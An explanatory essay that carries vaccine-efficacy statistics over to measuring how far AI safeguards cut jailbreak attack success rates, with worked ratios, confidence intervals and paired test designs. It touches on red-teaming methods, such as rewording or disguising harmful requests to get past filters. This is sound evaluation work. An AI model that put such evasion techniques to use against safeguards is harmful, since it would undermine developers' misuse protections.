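# Vaccine efficacy as a measure of how much a safeguard reduces jailbreak success

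## What vaccine efficacy and attack success rate each measure

Vaccine efficacy (VE) is the proportion by which a vaccine lowers the risk of a disease in a randomised trial. Investigators give the vaccine to one group but not to a control group, then count how many people fall ill in each. Developers of AI models have a similar task when they add a safeguard, such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests or putting a filter in front of it. They want to know how much the safeguard reduces the success rate of jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to give help it should refuse.

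The efficacy formula can be applied to those counts unchanged, but it is less clear that the result means the same thing. No published study appears to have computed a vaccine-style efficacy for jailbreaks, so applying the formula this way combines two separate literatures, and each step needs checking against the assumptions of a vaccine trial.

### Efficacy in a vaccine trial

Suppose 2,000 people join a trial. A thousand get the vaccine and a thousand get a placebo, an injection that does nothing against the disease. Six months later 100 people in the control group have fallen ill, and 10 in the vaccine group. Epidemiologists call the share of a group that becomes ill during a stated period its attack rate, or cumulative incidence, so the attack rates here are 0.10 and 0.01. Efficacy is one minus their ratio:

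$$VE = 1 - \frac{0.01}{0.10} = 0.90$$

or 90%. Without the vaccine, the vaccine group should have had about 100 cases, like the control group. It had 10. The 90% is the share of expected cases that did not happen, in these people over these six months.

With an efficacy of 90%, the share of vaccinated people who fall ill can be well below 10%. It was 1% in the invented trial, and in real trials it can be far smaller. *Considerations in Understanding Vaccine Effectiveness* (Lau and Aw, 2022) gives figures for BNT162b2, the Pfizer/BioNTech COVID-19 vaccine. There were 8 cases among 18,198 vaccinated people and 162 among 18,325 on placebo, for an efficacy of about 95%. If 5% of the vaccinated group had fallen ill, there would have been about 900 cases. Because COVID-19 was uncommon in both groups, the difference between the two risks was only 0.84 percentage points, or one case prevented for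 every 119 people vaccinated.

A vaccine can have 90% efficacy without making nine in ten recipients immune. One vaccine might cut everyone's risk from 10% to 1%, which would give about 10 cases among 1,000 recipients. Another might make 900 of them completely immune and leave the other 100 at 10% risk, which would also give about 10 cases. Epidemiologists call the first kind of protection leaky and the second all-or-none, and a count of cases at the end of a trial cannot distinguish them. It is easy to mistake efficacy for the share of recipients who are immune. Reason's *Vaccines Are 100% Effective at Preventing COVID-19 Hospitalizations and Deaths* relays a correction of this mistake in the Lancet by Piero Olliaro, an infectious disease specialist at Oxford, who thought an ambiguous editorial in the same journal might have led readers to make it.

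The measure dates from 1915, when Greenwood and Yule, in *The Statistics of Anti-typhoid and Anti-cholera Inoculations*, called it "efficiency" and defined it as the number of people an inoculation saves divided by the number it might have saved. They warned against treating it as a fixed property of the inoculation. In a model they fitted to six cholera outbreaks, the same inoculation had an efficiency of 77% if nine in ten uninoculated people caught the disease and 91% if one in ten did.

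Greenwood and Yule also set out three conditions for a fair comparison. The two groups must be alike in every way that matters to the disease, they must have the same effective exposure to it, and the decision about who counts as inoculated must be independent of the decision about who counts as ill. Their army typhoid data raised problems with the first two. The inoculated men had volunteered and might also have been more careful about cleanliness, though Greenwood and Yule concluded that this made no material difference in those regiments. Inoculation also continued after the troops arrived abroad, which left the groups ill-defined. Counting every man inoculated by the last return gives 56 cases among 10,378 inoculated men and 272 among 8,936 others. Halloran, Struchiner and Longini (1997) calculate an efficacy of 0.82 from these figures in *Study Designs for Evaluating Different Efficacy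 and Effectiveness Aspects of Vaccines*. Counting only the men already inoculated on arrival changes the denominators to 6,815 and 11,668, which lowers the efficacy to 0.65 with the same cases of disease.

Modern trials avoid most of this by assigning the vaccine at random. Halloran et al. (2010), in the textbook chapter *Evaluating Protective Effects of Vaccination*, hold that randomisation essentially meets all three conditions. They caution that although randomisation makes exposure equal between the groups on average, some people in each group may never encounter the pathogen, and the investigators don't control who does.

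Epidemiologists use "efficacy" for how well a vaccine performs in a trial and "effectiveness" for how well it performs in ordinary use, although *Toward Standardizing a Lexicon of Infectious Disease Modeling Terms* notes that many disease models mix the two up. The two can differ greatly. *Oral Cholera Vaccine Efficacy and Effectiveness* explains that trials can predict routine practice poorly, partly because they often pick suitable subjects and closely supervise every dose. People who believe a vaccine protects them may also mix more freely and so be exposed to more infection. Pathogens also change. Lau and Aw report that the effectiveness of COVID-19 vaccines against infection fell from 90% to around 80% when the Delta variant took over in 2021.

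### Jailbreaks and the attack success rate

Red teaming means attacking a system to find out where it fails. For a language model, the red team (which may consist of people, other models or both) starts from a list of harmful requests, such as one for help building a phishing website, and tries to get the model to comply. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, observe that red teaming traditionally served to find examples of bad behaviour, but developers and researchers increasingly use it to produce numbers.

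The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of tested harmful requests on which an attack succeeds within a stated number of attempts. A judge determines whether an attempt succeeded. The judge can be a person, a simple rule that checks for certain phrases, or another language model that reads the response and returns yes or no.

The name is misleading, as Chouldechova and colleagues point out, because the ASR counts goals rather than attacks. If a red team tries 50 rewordings of the phishing request and one works, that is normally recorded as one success out of one request, and the 49 failures are not counted. An ASR therefore depends on how many tries the red team allowed itself.

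Attack success rate (ASR) also depends on the choice of attack. Most attack methods have settings, and a published ASR often covers only one combination of them. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) proposes also reporting union coverage, the share of requests that at least one tested variant can break. Suppose two variants each succeed on 30 out of 100 requests, with no overlap. Each has an ASR of 30%, but an attacker who tries both succeeds on 60 requests.

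The word "attack" means different things in the two fields. In epidemiology, the attack rate is the proportion of people in a group who become ill. In jailbreak research, the attack success rate (ASR) is the proportion of requests on which an attacker got what they wanted. The denominators also differ. A vaccine trial's attack rate includes everyone in the group, even those who never came near an infected person, while an ASR includes only requests that were attacked at least once.

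### Putting the two side by side

To carry the formula over, a developer tests the same model with the safeguard and without it. The model with the safeguard is the guarded arm and the model without it the unguarded arm. Then

$$\text{safeguard efficacy} = 1 - \frac{ASR_{\text{guarded}}}{ASR_{\text{unguarded}}}$$

If attacks succeed on 120 of 200 requests in the unguarded arm and on 12 of the same 200 in the guarded arm, the ASRs are 0.60 and 0.06 and the efficacy is 90%, the same as for the invented vaccine. The parts correspond like this:

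| Vaccine trial | Safeguard test |
|---|---|
| Person | Harmful request |
| Vaccine | Safeguard |
| Vaccine group and control group | Guarded arm and unguarded arm |
| Exposure to the pathogen | Attempt |
| Strain of the pathogen | Attack method and its settings |
| Period of follow-up | Number of attempts allowed |
| Diagnosis | Judge's verdict |
| Attack rate | Attack success rate |
| Vaccine efficacy | Safeguard efficacy |

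Some of these pairs fit better than others. The top row is, I think it is fair to say, the oddest.

Requests correspond to trial participants for counting, but for little else. In a vaccine trial, the people who receive the vaccine are also the people the investigators count, whereas a developer applies a safeguard to a model and counts requests. Testing a thousand requests can show how protection varies across requests, but not whether the same safeguard would work on another model.

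A red team attacks with every request, whereas participants in a vaccine trial are exposed only if the infection reaches them. This difference affects the measured efficacy. In a 1930s whooping cough study reworked by Halloran and colleagues, efficacy was 0.85 based on cases over all the children's time at risk, but 0.61 among children who had a case in their own household. An ASR is more like the household figure, so 90% efficacy for a safeguard is not directly comparable to 90% efficacy in a field trial.

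The distinction between efficacy and effectiveness is easier to apply to safeguards. A red-team test measures efficacy at best. Effectiveness would be the reduction in successful jailbreaks among people who use the model after release, with whatever attacks they try.

### The nearest precedents

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) already includes a simulation that compares a model with and without its safeguards. One curve gives the probability that a misuse attempt succeeds within a given time without safeguards, and another gives the same probability with them. The simulation combines these curves with the number of attempts and the expected damage per success to estimate yearly risk. An efficacy figure would be based on the ratio of the two probabilities and would leave out the damage.

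The closest precedent for the medical half of the analogy is a comparison by Chouldechova and colleagues between ASRs and the results of a clinical trial (of a treatment, not a vaccine). They imagine a new jailbreak with an ASR of 0.65 and an older one with 0.40, then a trial in which 65% of patients on a new treatment survive three years, against 40% on standard care. Both pairs of numbers are indisputable as descriptions of what happened. Calling the treatment superior is a bigger claim because it concerns patients outside the trial. For that claim, the observed rates are only estimates of an estimand, the exact quantity the study is meant to estimate, such as three-year survival in the whole patient population.

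Suppose the researchers had compared two-year survival on the new treatment with three-year survival on standard care. The patients on standard care would have had an extra year in which to die, and a larger sample would not fix that. A competent medical journal would reject the comparison, but Chouldechova and colleagues find that red-teaming studies make similar ones quite often. In one study, a method with an ASR of 0.89 appeared far better than a rival with 0.31, but it had 392 responses per request in which to find a success, while the rival had one.

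From this they derive two conditions that are together sufficient for a meaningful comparison of ASRs. Conceptual coherence requires that the estimands be worth comparing, and the two-year and three-year survival rates fail this condition. Measurement validity requires that each ASR measure its estimand. These conditions resemble Greenwood and Yule's, in that equal exposure of the two arms is much of what conceptual coherence requires, and a diagnosis influenced by knowing who was inoculated violates measurement validity.

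Harmless requests in a test set can make the attack success rate invalid, even before a judge reads any responses. Chouldechova and colleagues found a request for tips on using adult dating apps in a published set of 160 supposedly harmful requests. Of the ten requests about political activities, they thought one clearly broke the provider's policy, seven were borderline and two were plainly fine. Requests like these would lower a safeguard's measured efficacy. Suppose 30 of 100 requests are harmless and both arms answer all 30, as they should. Of the 70 harmful requests, attacks succeed on 60 in the unguarded arm and 6 in the guarded arm, so the safeguard has stopped 90% of the successful attacks. But a judge that marks every answered request as a success will record 90 successes in the unguarded arm and 36 in the guarded arm, for an efficacy of 60%.

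A safeguard that refuses every request has an ASR of zero and an efficacy of 100%, but nobody would want to use the model. Chouldechova and colleagues make the parallel point that a medical treatment with a better survival rate is not necessarily superior if its side effects are bad enough. Efficacy measures only one effect of an intervention, so a developer has to count wrongly refused requests separately, as researchers count adverse reactions in a trial.

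Both conditions concern the comparison of one ASR with another. Interpreting the result like a vaccine's efficacy also requires a successful jailbreak to be the same kind of endpoint as a case of disease. It may not be, because a diagnosis records an illness that a person actually had, while a judge's verdict records that a response met a written standard, whether or not anybody could have done harm with it.

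## Choosing the ratio and computing it in a vaccine trial

Efficacy has so far meant one minus a ratio of two attack rates, which is the easiest version to explain. Vaccine trials also use several others, and large trials often divide cases by the time people spent at risk. All of these versions have the form $VE = 1 - \theta$, where θ (theta) is a ratio comparing the vaccine group with the control group. Fay, Follmann and colleagues (2026), in *Vaccine Efficacy Estimands Implied by Common Estimators*, work out what five common choices of θ estimate. The five are nearly equal when a disease is rare, but they can differ widely for jailbreaks, which can succeed on most of the requests in a test.

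### Five versions of the ratio

Suppose 500 of 1,000 people in the control group catch a common disease within a year, compared with 150 of 1,000 in the vaccine group. Let $F_0(\tau)$ be the probability that someone in the control group has fallen ill by time τ (tau), the end of the trial, and $F_1(\tau)$ the same probability for the vaccine group. Here $F_0(\tau) = 0.50$ and $F_1(\tau) = 0.15$.

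The familiar version uses cumulative incidence:

$$VE_{CI} = 1 - \frac{F_1(\tau)}{F_0(\tau)}$$

This gives 70%, meaning vaccinated people were on average 70% less likely to fall ill during the year. The calculation uses only the final counts, so someone who falls ill in the last week counts the same as someone who falls ill in the first.

The incidence rate version takes time into account. Investigators divide the cases in each group by its person-time, the total time its members spent at risk, so a person who falls ill after three months contributes three months. If $S(t) = 1 - F(t)$ is the share of a group still well at time $t$, the average time at risk is $\mu(\tau) = \int_0^\tau S(t)\,dt$, and

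$$VE_{IR} = 1 - \frac{F_1(\tau)/\mu_1(\tau)}{F_0(\tau)/\mu_0(\tau)}$$

If people in each group fall ill at a steady rate, the control group spends about 721 person-years at risk and the vaccine group 923. Efficacy is then $1 - (150/923)/(500/721)$, or 77%. This is higher than before because many people in the control group fell ill early and stopped being at risk, so their 500 cases are divided by fewer person-years. A value of 70% would mean that vaccinated people fell ill at a 70% lower rate per year at risk.

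Two more versions use the hazard, written $\lambda(t)$, which is the rate at which first cases occur at a given moment among people who are still well. The Cox model, a standard method for this kind of data, assumes that the ratio of the two groups' hazards stays the same throughout the trial. It needs only the order in which people fell ill, as Halloran et al. point out, and not the dates. If the assumption holds, a $VE_{Cox}$ of 70% says that at any moment the vaccinated people who are still well are falling ill at a 70% lower rate than their counterparts in the control group. If it fails, the model still produces a number, and without dropouts that number settles on the θ that solves

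$$\theta = \frac{\int_0^\tau w(t)\,\lambda_1(t)\,dt}{\int_0^\tau w(t)\,\lambda_0(t)\,dt}, \qquad w(t) = \frac{S_1(t)\,S_0(t)}{\theta S_1(t) + S_0(t)}$$

with $VE_{Cox} = 1 - \theta$. This is an average of the hazards in one group over an average in the other, with more weight on the early part of the trial. But θ also appears inside the weights, and it is hard to put that into plain words for anybody.

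Even a constant hazard ratio describes groups, not individuals. In *How to interpret hazard ratios*, Bartlett, Magirr and Morris (2026) defend it as a causal effect on a population but reject the common textbook reading that each person's hazard falls by that factor. People differ in unmeasured ways that affect who is still well later. Bartlett and colleagues suggest that a ratio or difference of risks at a chosen date may be a better way to report an effect.

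The cumulative hazard version adds up each group's hazard over the whole trial, $\Lambda(\tau) = \int_0^\tau \lambda(t)\,dt$, and takes the ratio of the totals:

$$VE_{CH} = 1 - \frac{\Lambda_1(\tau)}{\Lambda_0(\tau)} = 1 - \frac{\ln S_1(\tau)}{\ln S_0(\tau)}$$

In the invented trial, $\ln 0.85 / \ln 0.50$ is 0.234, so efficacy is again 77%. An efficacy of 70% means that the share of vaccinated people who stay well equals the share of the control group who stay well, raised to the power 0.30. If 90% stay well without the vaccine, 96.9% do with it. Fay and colleagues concede that this explanation isn't simple for lay readers either, and that trials rarely if ever report this measure. They like the measure because it equals the Cox figure when the hazard ratio is constant and still has a definite meaning when the ratio varies.

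Last comes the odds ratio, which compares the number of people who fell ill with the number who did not:

$$VE_{odds} = 1 - \frac{F_1(\tau)/(1-F_1(\tau))}{F_0(\tau)/(1-F_0(\tau))}$$

Efficacy can also be calculated from the odds ratio. The odds of falling ill are 150 to 850 in the vaccine group and 500 to 500 in the control group, which gives an efficacy of 82%. A value of 70% would mean that vaccination lowers the odds of falling ill by 70%. Epidemiologists use the odds ratio mainly in case-control studies, which start from people who are already ill and so cannot measure the overall risk. Fay and colleagues know of no mechanism of vaccine action that would be a reason to choose it.

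A developer who has only two attack success rates (ASRs) can compute the cumulative incidence, cumulative hazard and odds versions of vaccine efficacy. To compute the incidence rate and Cox versions, the developer needs a record of the attempt on which each request first succeeded.

### How far the versions part

Whenever a vaccine works, $VE_{CI} < VE_{CH} < VE_{odds}$. The reason shows up if the last two are written as series. For a group with risk $F$, the cumulative hazard and the odds are

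$$-\ln(1-F) = F + \frac{F^2}{2} + \frac{F^3}{3} + \dots \qquad \frac{F}{1-F} = F + F^2 + F^3 + \dots$$

The cumulative hazard and the odds are both larger than the risk, and the proportional difference grows with the risk. Because the control group has the higher risk, using either measure in place of the risk lowers θ and raises efficacy, and the odds do so more. At a risk of 1% the differences are negligible, but at 50% the cumulative hazard is 0.69 and the odds are 1.

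Fay and colleagues calculated the largest possible difference between adjacent measures in this ordering. It is 0.13 percentage points when the control risk is 1%, 1.32 at 10%, 4.45 at 30% and 8.61 at 50%. The maximum is the same for both adjacent pairs, so $VE_{CH}$ lies roughly midway between the other two measures. The control risk in a vaccine trial is seldom far above the low end of this 1% to 50% range.

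In jailbreak tests, the control arm's success rate can start at the highest rates covered by those calculations. One of the published methods that Chouldechova and colleagues examined had an ASR of 0.89, and it is not unusual for attacks to succeed on at least half the requests in a control arm when the model has no safeguard and the attacker has many tries. The table compares the three versions for the BNT162b2 trial, the invented vaccine, the safeguard example used earlier, and a much weaker safeguard.

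| Test | Control or unguarded risk | Vaccine or guarded risk | $VE_{CI}$ | $VE_{CH}$ | $VE_{odds}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BNT162b2, first result | 0.88% | 0.04% | 95.0% | 95.0% | 95.1% |
| Invented vaccine | 50% | 15% | 70.0% | 76.6% | 82.4% |
| Strong safeguard | 60% | 6% | 90.0% | 93.2% | 95.7% |
| Weak safeguard | 90% | 60% | 33.3% | 60.2% | 83.3% |

In the last row, successful attacks fall from 180 to 120 out of 200 requests, a reduction of one third. Using the odds ratio to report this as 83% efficacy would be arithmetically correct but badly misleading, since most readers would think that five in six successful attacks had stopped.

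The other two versions, the incidence rate and Cox figures, can vary with when the protection acts. Fay and colleagues compared several imaginary trials with the same final risks, including 50% in the control group. When the vaccine did nothing for the first half of the trial and then worked, both figures were close to the cumulative incidence figure. When it worked very well early and its effect dropped sharply near the end, they were close to the odds figure. Two safeguards with identical ASRs could also have different incidence rate and Cox figures if one mostly blocked early attempts and the other mostly blocked late ones.

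These considerations don't single out one correct ratio. Fay and colleagues list eight desirable properties of an estimand, including that it is simple, doesn't depend on a model being true, and applies in other settings, but they note that these properties compete. For example, choosing a ratio that stays constant as exposure accumulates requires knowing how the protection works, because the cumulative incidence ratio stays constant if protection is all-or-none and the hazard ratio does if it is leaky. Their firmest advice is to name the ratio before seeing the data. This prevents people from picking whichever ratio gives the highest efficacy, which would raise the estimate by a fraction of a percentage point in a typical vaccine trial but by 50 points for the weak safeguard.

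Cumulative incidence seems the natural default for safeguards, since it has the plainest reading and needs only the two ASRs. The term safeguard efficacy therefore keeps that meaning here. A reader who comes across an efficacy based on odds can convert it if the control risk is also given:

$$\theta_{CI} = \frac{\theta_{odds}}{1 - F_0 + \theta_{odds}F_0}$$

For the weak safeguard, $\theta_{odds}$ is 0.167 and $F_0$ is 0.9, which gives back a $\theta_{CI}$ of 0.667 and an efficacy of 33%.

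### The first BNT162b2 result

The Pfizer/BioNTech trial gave participants two injections, 21 days apart, of either the vaccine BNT162b2 or a saltwater placebo. According to *Safety and Efficacy of the BNT162b2 mRNA Covid-19 Vaccine* (2020), which first reported the result in full, 43,448 people received injections. The 8 vaccine cases and 162 placebo cases given earlier are those that began at least seven days after the second dose.

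The headline figure of 95% is an incidence rate efficacy. The follow-up times are in the US Food and Drug Administration's briefing for its vaccine advisers, *Pfizer-BioNTech COVID-19 Vaccine VRBPAC Briefing Document* (2020), which gives 2,214 person-years for the vaccine group and 2,222 for the placebo group. That works out at only about 46 days per person. The rates are

$$\frac{8}{2.214} = 3.6 \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{162}{2.222} = 72.9$$

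cases per 1,000 person-years, and

$$VE_{IR} = 1 - \frac{3.6}{72.9} = 0.95$$

Dividing by the number of people (18,198 and 18,325) instead of person-years changes the result by about 0.02 percentage points. All five ratios give 95% because follow-up was almost the same in the two groups and fewer than 1% of the placebo group fell ill.

### How precise the figure is

Eight is a small number of cases, and with slightly different luck it might have been five or twelve. Halloran et al. give a simple interval for the ratio of two risks that works on the logarithm of the ratio, where the uncertainty is roughly symmetrical. Let $c_1$ and $c_0$ be the numbers of cases in the vaccine and control groups and $N_1$ and $N_0$ the numbers of people. Then the estimated ratio is $\hat\theta = (c_1/N_1)/(c_0/N_0)$, and the variance of its logarithm is approximately

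$$\hat\sigma^2 = \frac{1}{c_1} - \frac{1}{N_1} + \frac{1}{c_0} - \frac{1}{N_0}$$

(The textbook prints plus signs in front of the $1/N$ terms. That must be a slip, because its own unexpanded formula gives minus signs.) The 95% interval for efficacy runs from

$$1 - \exp(\ln\hat\theta + 1.96\,\hat\sigma) \quad\text{to}\quad 1 - \exp(\ln\hat\theta - 1.96\,\hat\sigma)$$

For BNT162b2, $\ln\hat\theta$ is −3.00 and $\hat\sigma$ is 0.362, so the interval is 89.9% to 97.6%, which extends further below the 95% estimate than above it. Almost all of the variance comes from the $1/8$ term, where 8 is the number of cases in the vaccine group. If the trial had enrolled twice as many people but found the same number of cases in each group, the interval would have been almost the same.

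The trial's statisticians used a Bayesian method and got an interval of 90.3% to 97.6%. They modelled the probability that a case falls in the vaccine group, starting with a prior distribution whose average corresponds to an efficacy of about 30% and updating it with the 170 cases. The FDA briefing also gives an exact Clopper-Pearson interval of 90.0% to 97.9%. With this much data, the choice of method makes little difference.

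The simple formula is less dependable for a small safeguard test. Vaccine researchers often drop the $1/N$ terms because $N is enormous$. Dropping them for the weak safeguard, with 120 and 180 successes out of 200, would make the variance more than three times its correct value. The formula also assumes that the two groups contain different people, but a developer may put the same 200 requests through both arms. Subject to that caveat, the strong safeguard, with 12 successes against 120, has an efficacy of 90% and an interval of roughly 82% to 94%.

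The formula fails when a safeguard lets nothing through, because $1/c_1$ becomes $1/0$. Exact methods still work, but the intervals they give can be wide. Among trial participants aged 75 or over, there were no cases in the vaccine group and five in the placebo group. The estimated efficacy was 100%, with an interval from −12% to 100%, so the data for that age group alone could not rule out a vaccine that did slight harm. Small counts also bias the estimate. Halloran et al. describe simulations in which the bias was small once the placebo group had more than about 70 cases but could be substantial with few. The best correction tested was to add one to both the number of cases and the number of people in the placebo group.

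### Cases that come too early to count

The counts of 8 and 162 leave out people who fell ill before the seventh day after the second dose. Vaccine trials commonly do this because the immune system needs time to respond, and investigators want to know how well the vaccine works once it has. Fay and colleagues call this waiting time the ramp-up period. In the BNT162b2 trial, the two groups fell ill at about the same pace until roughly 14 days after the first dose, after which the vaccinated group fell ill more slowly.

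The FDA briefing also counts cases from the first dose onwards:

| Period | Vaccine cases | Placebo cases | Efficacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First dose to second dose | 39 | 82 | 52.4% |
| Second dose to 7 days after | 2 | 21 | 90.5% |
| From 7 days after second dose | 9 | 172 | 94.8% |
| Whole period | 50 | 275 | 82.0% |

So 41 of the vaccine group's 50 cases came before the official count began. The 82% is close to an intention-to-treat result, which compares everyone according to the group they were randomised to, whatever happened afterwards. It leaves out 296 of the 43,651 people randomised, including 99 who never had an injection. It measures efficacy among people who started the course, including the weeks when the vaccine had barely begun to work. The 95% measures efficacy among people who completed the course and were still free of COVID-19 a week later.

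Neither figure is wrong, but they can be a long way apart when much of the disease comes early. Suppose a vaccine does nothing during ramp-up, and call the end of that period $t_{RU}$. Fay and colleagues give the relation between the efficacy after ramp-up, $VE^*_{CI}$, and the intention-to-treat efficacy:

$$VE^*_{CI} = VE_{CI} \times \frac{F_0(\tau)}{F_0(\tau) - F_0(t_{RU})}$$

Suppose a trial has 1,000 people in each group. During ramp-up, 40 people in each group fall ill, and afterward 60 more do in the control group and 6 more in the vaccine group. The totals are 100 and 46, so the intention-to-treat efficacy is 54%. Multiplying by $0.10/(0.10 - 0.04)$ gives 90% for the later period. Longer follow-up would narrow the gap between the two estimates, because the 40 early cases would make up less of each total.

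Leaving out early cases can bias the result, though. Randomisation makes the two groups alike, on average, on the day of the first injection. By the time counting begins, people who have already fallen ill have been removed from each group. If the vaccine has started to work, fewer will have been removed from the vaccine group, and the groups may no longer be alike. In the BNT162b2 trial, 103 people in the placebo group and 41 in the vaccine group had fallen ill with COVID-19 by then. If the extra 62 were unusually exposed, say because they worked on hospital wards, people like them were still in the vaccine group when counting started, which would make the vaccine look a little less effective than it was. With more than 20,000 people in each group, 62 cannot have made much difference.

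The bias can also make a vaccine look better than it is. Fay and colleagues construct a case in which a vaccine doubles the hazard at the start, becomes protective during ramp-up, and cuts the hazard by 30% after that. An analysis that begins after ramp-up gives an efficacy of 30%, even though more people have fallen ill in the vaccine group than in the control group by the end of the trial. Fay and colleagues think such an extreme case is unlikely, but they recommend plotting the cases in both groups from the day of randomisation and also reporting an intention-to-treat estimate.

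Investigators also drop people after randomisation for reasons other than early illness. The main BNT162b2 analysis left out people who missed the second dose or had it outside the permitted window, and these were split evenly, with 1,550 in the vaccine group and 1,561 in the placebo group. But "other important protocol deviations" removed 311 people from the vaccine group and only 60 from the placebo group. The FDA judged the exclusions generally balanced overall. Efficacy from seven days after the second dose was still 94.8% in an analysis that included nearly all of the excluded people, so the imbalance, though it looks odd, can't explain the result.

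A safeguard such as a filter works from the first request it screens, so a developer has no ramp-up period to justify ignoring early successful jailbreaks. Fay and colleagues note that a vaccine trial could avoid the bias by keeping every participant away from the infection until the vaccine has taken effect, but they dismiss this as impractical. Safeguard tests ordinarily work this way, because the developer installs the safeguard before the red team starts. A developer can still reintroduce the bias by discarding requests afterwards, for example those on which the filter crashed or timed out. If the safeguard is weakest on those requests, discarding them will make it look better than it is. The intention-to-treat rule would prevent this by keeping every request in the arm it was assigned to.

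### How much efficacy is enough

In June 2020, before any COVID-19 vaccine had efficacy results, the FDA issued guidance to manufacturers, reprinted in *Development, authorization and licensure of vaccines to prevent COVID-19* (2020). It recommended, but did not legally require, an efficacy estimate of at least 50% in a placebo-controlled trial, with the lower end of the confidence interval above 30%.

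The required size of a trial depends largely on the second condition. By the interval formula above, without the $1/N$ terms, a vaccine with an observed efficacy of 50% needs about 153 cases, 51 in the vaccine group and 102 in the control group, before the lower end reaches 30%. The final analysis of the BNT162b2 trial was due once at least 164 cases had occurred. The trial's own success criterion was a probability above 99.5% that the true efficacy exceeded 30%, and the vaccine met it easily, with 8 cases against 162 in the control group.

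FDA slides from October 2020 explain the reason for these numbers. With many vaccines in late trials at once, a loose standard would make it more likely that a weak one passed. A weak vaccine could make it harder to test better ones. It could also become the comparator for later vaccines, which might only need to be not much worse, so the standard could drop a little each time.

FDA dropped these numbers in the October 2023 version of the guidance, *Development and Licensure of Vaccines to Prevent COVID-19*. Manufacturers now have to justify whatever estimate and lower bound they propose.

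If a developer adopted the 2020 thresholds for safeguards, the choice of ratio could determine whether a safeguard passes. The weak safeguard, which cuts successful attacks from 180 to 120 out of 200, has an efficacy of 33% by cumulative incidence, so it fails. It meets both thresholds if efficacy is calculated from cumulative hazards or odds.

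## Setting up the guarded and unguarded arms

All of these ratios compare a guarded arm with an unguarded one, so an efficacy figure depends on how the developer set up both. Vaccine trials assign people at random to make their groups alike. A developer can often match the arms more closely by giving the same request to one model with and without the safeguard. But "without the safeguard" can describe several different models, and the efficacy figure changes depending on which one the developer picks.

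### What a developer can randomise

The most direct copy of a vaccine trial would randomly assign 400 harmful requests, half to each arm. The two halves would be equally hard to jailbreak on average, but chance could still give one arm more of the easy requests.

Developers can also randomise the seed, the number that fixes the chance element in a model's choice of words. A request that fails with one seed may succeed with another. *evalci* (2026), which describes software for comparing models, warns that results from two tests of the same model can differ by more than the reported gap between two models. If the safeguard is a filter around an unchanged model, using the same seed in both arms removes this noise, because the filter screens the same response that the unguarded arm produced. This doesn't work for a retrained model, which would choose different words even with the same seed.

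Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against removing the noise by lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how much chance enters the model's responses. The model may behave differently at the new setting. In one of Miller's examples, lowering the temperature also triples the part of the variance that comes from the choice of questions, which rerunning cannot reduce.

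Human red-teamers are the closest thing to trial participants, and a developer can assign them to arms at random. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) covers experiments that measure how AI affects human performance by randomising people to use an AI system or not, but some of its advice also applies here. The unit of randomisation should reflect how people influence each other, so if red-teamers work in teams and share tricks, the developer should assign whole teams. The developer should also keep the model version fixed, since an update during the trial would change what the arms are testing.

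A red-teamer who has worked in one arm can't start afresh in the other, because they bring what they learned against the first model. Wang (2025) points out in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that people cannot forget their previous thoughts and nobody can undo a patient's treatment, whereas a model can answer the same question independently any number of times.

### Running each request in both arms

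A developer seldom needs to split the requests between the arms, because all 400 can go through both. Neither arm can then have the easier set. Statisticians call this a paired comparison. For the requests, it exactly meets Greenwood and Yule's condition that the two groups be alike.

Pairing also makes the comparison more precise. Some requests are easy to jailbreak in any arm and others are hard in every arm, and this variation cancels when each request serves as its own control. For a difference between two average scores $A$ and $B$ on $n$ questions, Miller gives the gain as

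$$\operatorname{Var}_{\text{paired}} = \operatorname{Var}_{\text{unpaired}} - \frac{2\operatorname{Cov}(x_A, x_B)}{n}$$

where $x_A$ and $x_B$ are the expected scores on a question. If those scores vary equally in both arms, with a correlation of 0.5 and no other noise, pairing cuts the variance in half. (Miller's paper prints a third for this example, but the formula gives a half.)

Running each question several times and averaging the results also makes smaller differences detectable. On a coding test with 164 questions, Wang estimates that two models must differ by about 11 percentage points before an unpaired comparison can tell them apart. Pairing lowers this to 8 points, and pairing with averaging lowers it to between 2 and 4. The average over ten runs estimates how often a single attempt succeeds. Counting a request as broken if any of the ten runs succeeds gives a higher ASR, because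 it estimates how often at least one of ten attempts succeeds.

The usual significance test for paired outcomes is McNemar's, which uses only the requests where the arms disagree. Let $b$ be the number of requests on which an attack succeeds only in the unguarded arm and $c$ the number on which it succeeds only in the guarded arm. If the safeguard had no effect, $b$ and $c$ should be about equal. *EvoSafeHarness* (2026) applies this test to a defence for AI agents, using the same 70 attack tasks with and without the defence in each of 15 settings. The defence significantly reduced the attack success rate in 13 of the settings.

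Two arms given the same request can still receive different attacks. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, disguised some of their requests using language models, which word the disguise differently each time. They therefore disguised each of those requests once and sent the same text to every arm. They also found that results collected on different days could drift by up to 10 points, which is a good reason to run both arms at the same time. If the attacker reacts to the model's replies, the two conversations diverge after the first answer, so only the request is paired.

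The filter in the guarded arm also has to receive the text it would receive in real use. Zhang and colleagues tested one filter on disguised requests. It blocked 28 to 30 out of 100 when it received the disguised text, as a deployed filter would, but 98 when it received the plain request behind the disguise. Attack success fell from between 25% and 48% to 1% as a result. They trace the mistake of giving the filter the plain request to published test code that has only one field for the prompt, so the disguised text and the plain request can't be stored separately.

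### One model at a time

Pairing makes a result more precise for the model under test, but it can't make the result apply to another model. Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, ran 100 jailbreak prompts against six open-weight models, with and without several published defences. One of them, Self-Denoised Smoothing, blanks out 30% of a prompt, has the model fill the gaps, and takes a majority vote over seven such versions. The efficacies here follow from their ASRs:

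| Model | ASR without defence | ASR with defence | Efficacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 4.1 | 56% | 28% | 50% |
| Phi-4 | 24% | 36% | −50% |
| Four other models | 0% | 0% | undefined |
| Average of all six | 13.3% | 10.7% | 20% |

A negative efficacy means that attacks succeeded more often with the defence than without it. The 20% for the average describes none of the six models. For four of them the formula divides zero by zero, because they refused every prompt without any help, and a defence can't lower an ASR of zero. (It can raise one: another defence took DeepSeek-R1 from 0% to 11%.)

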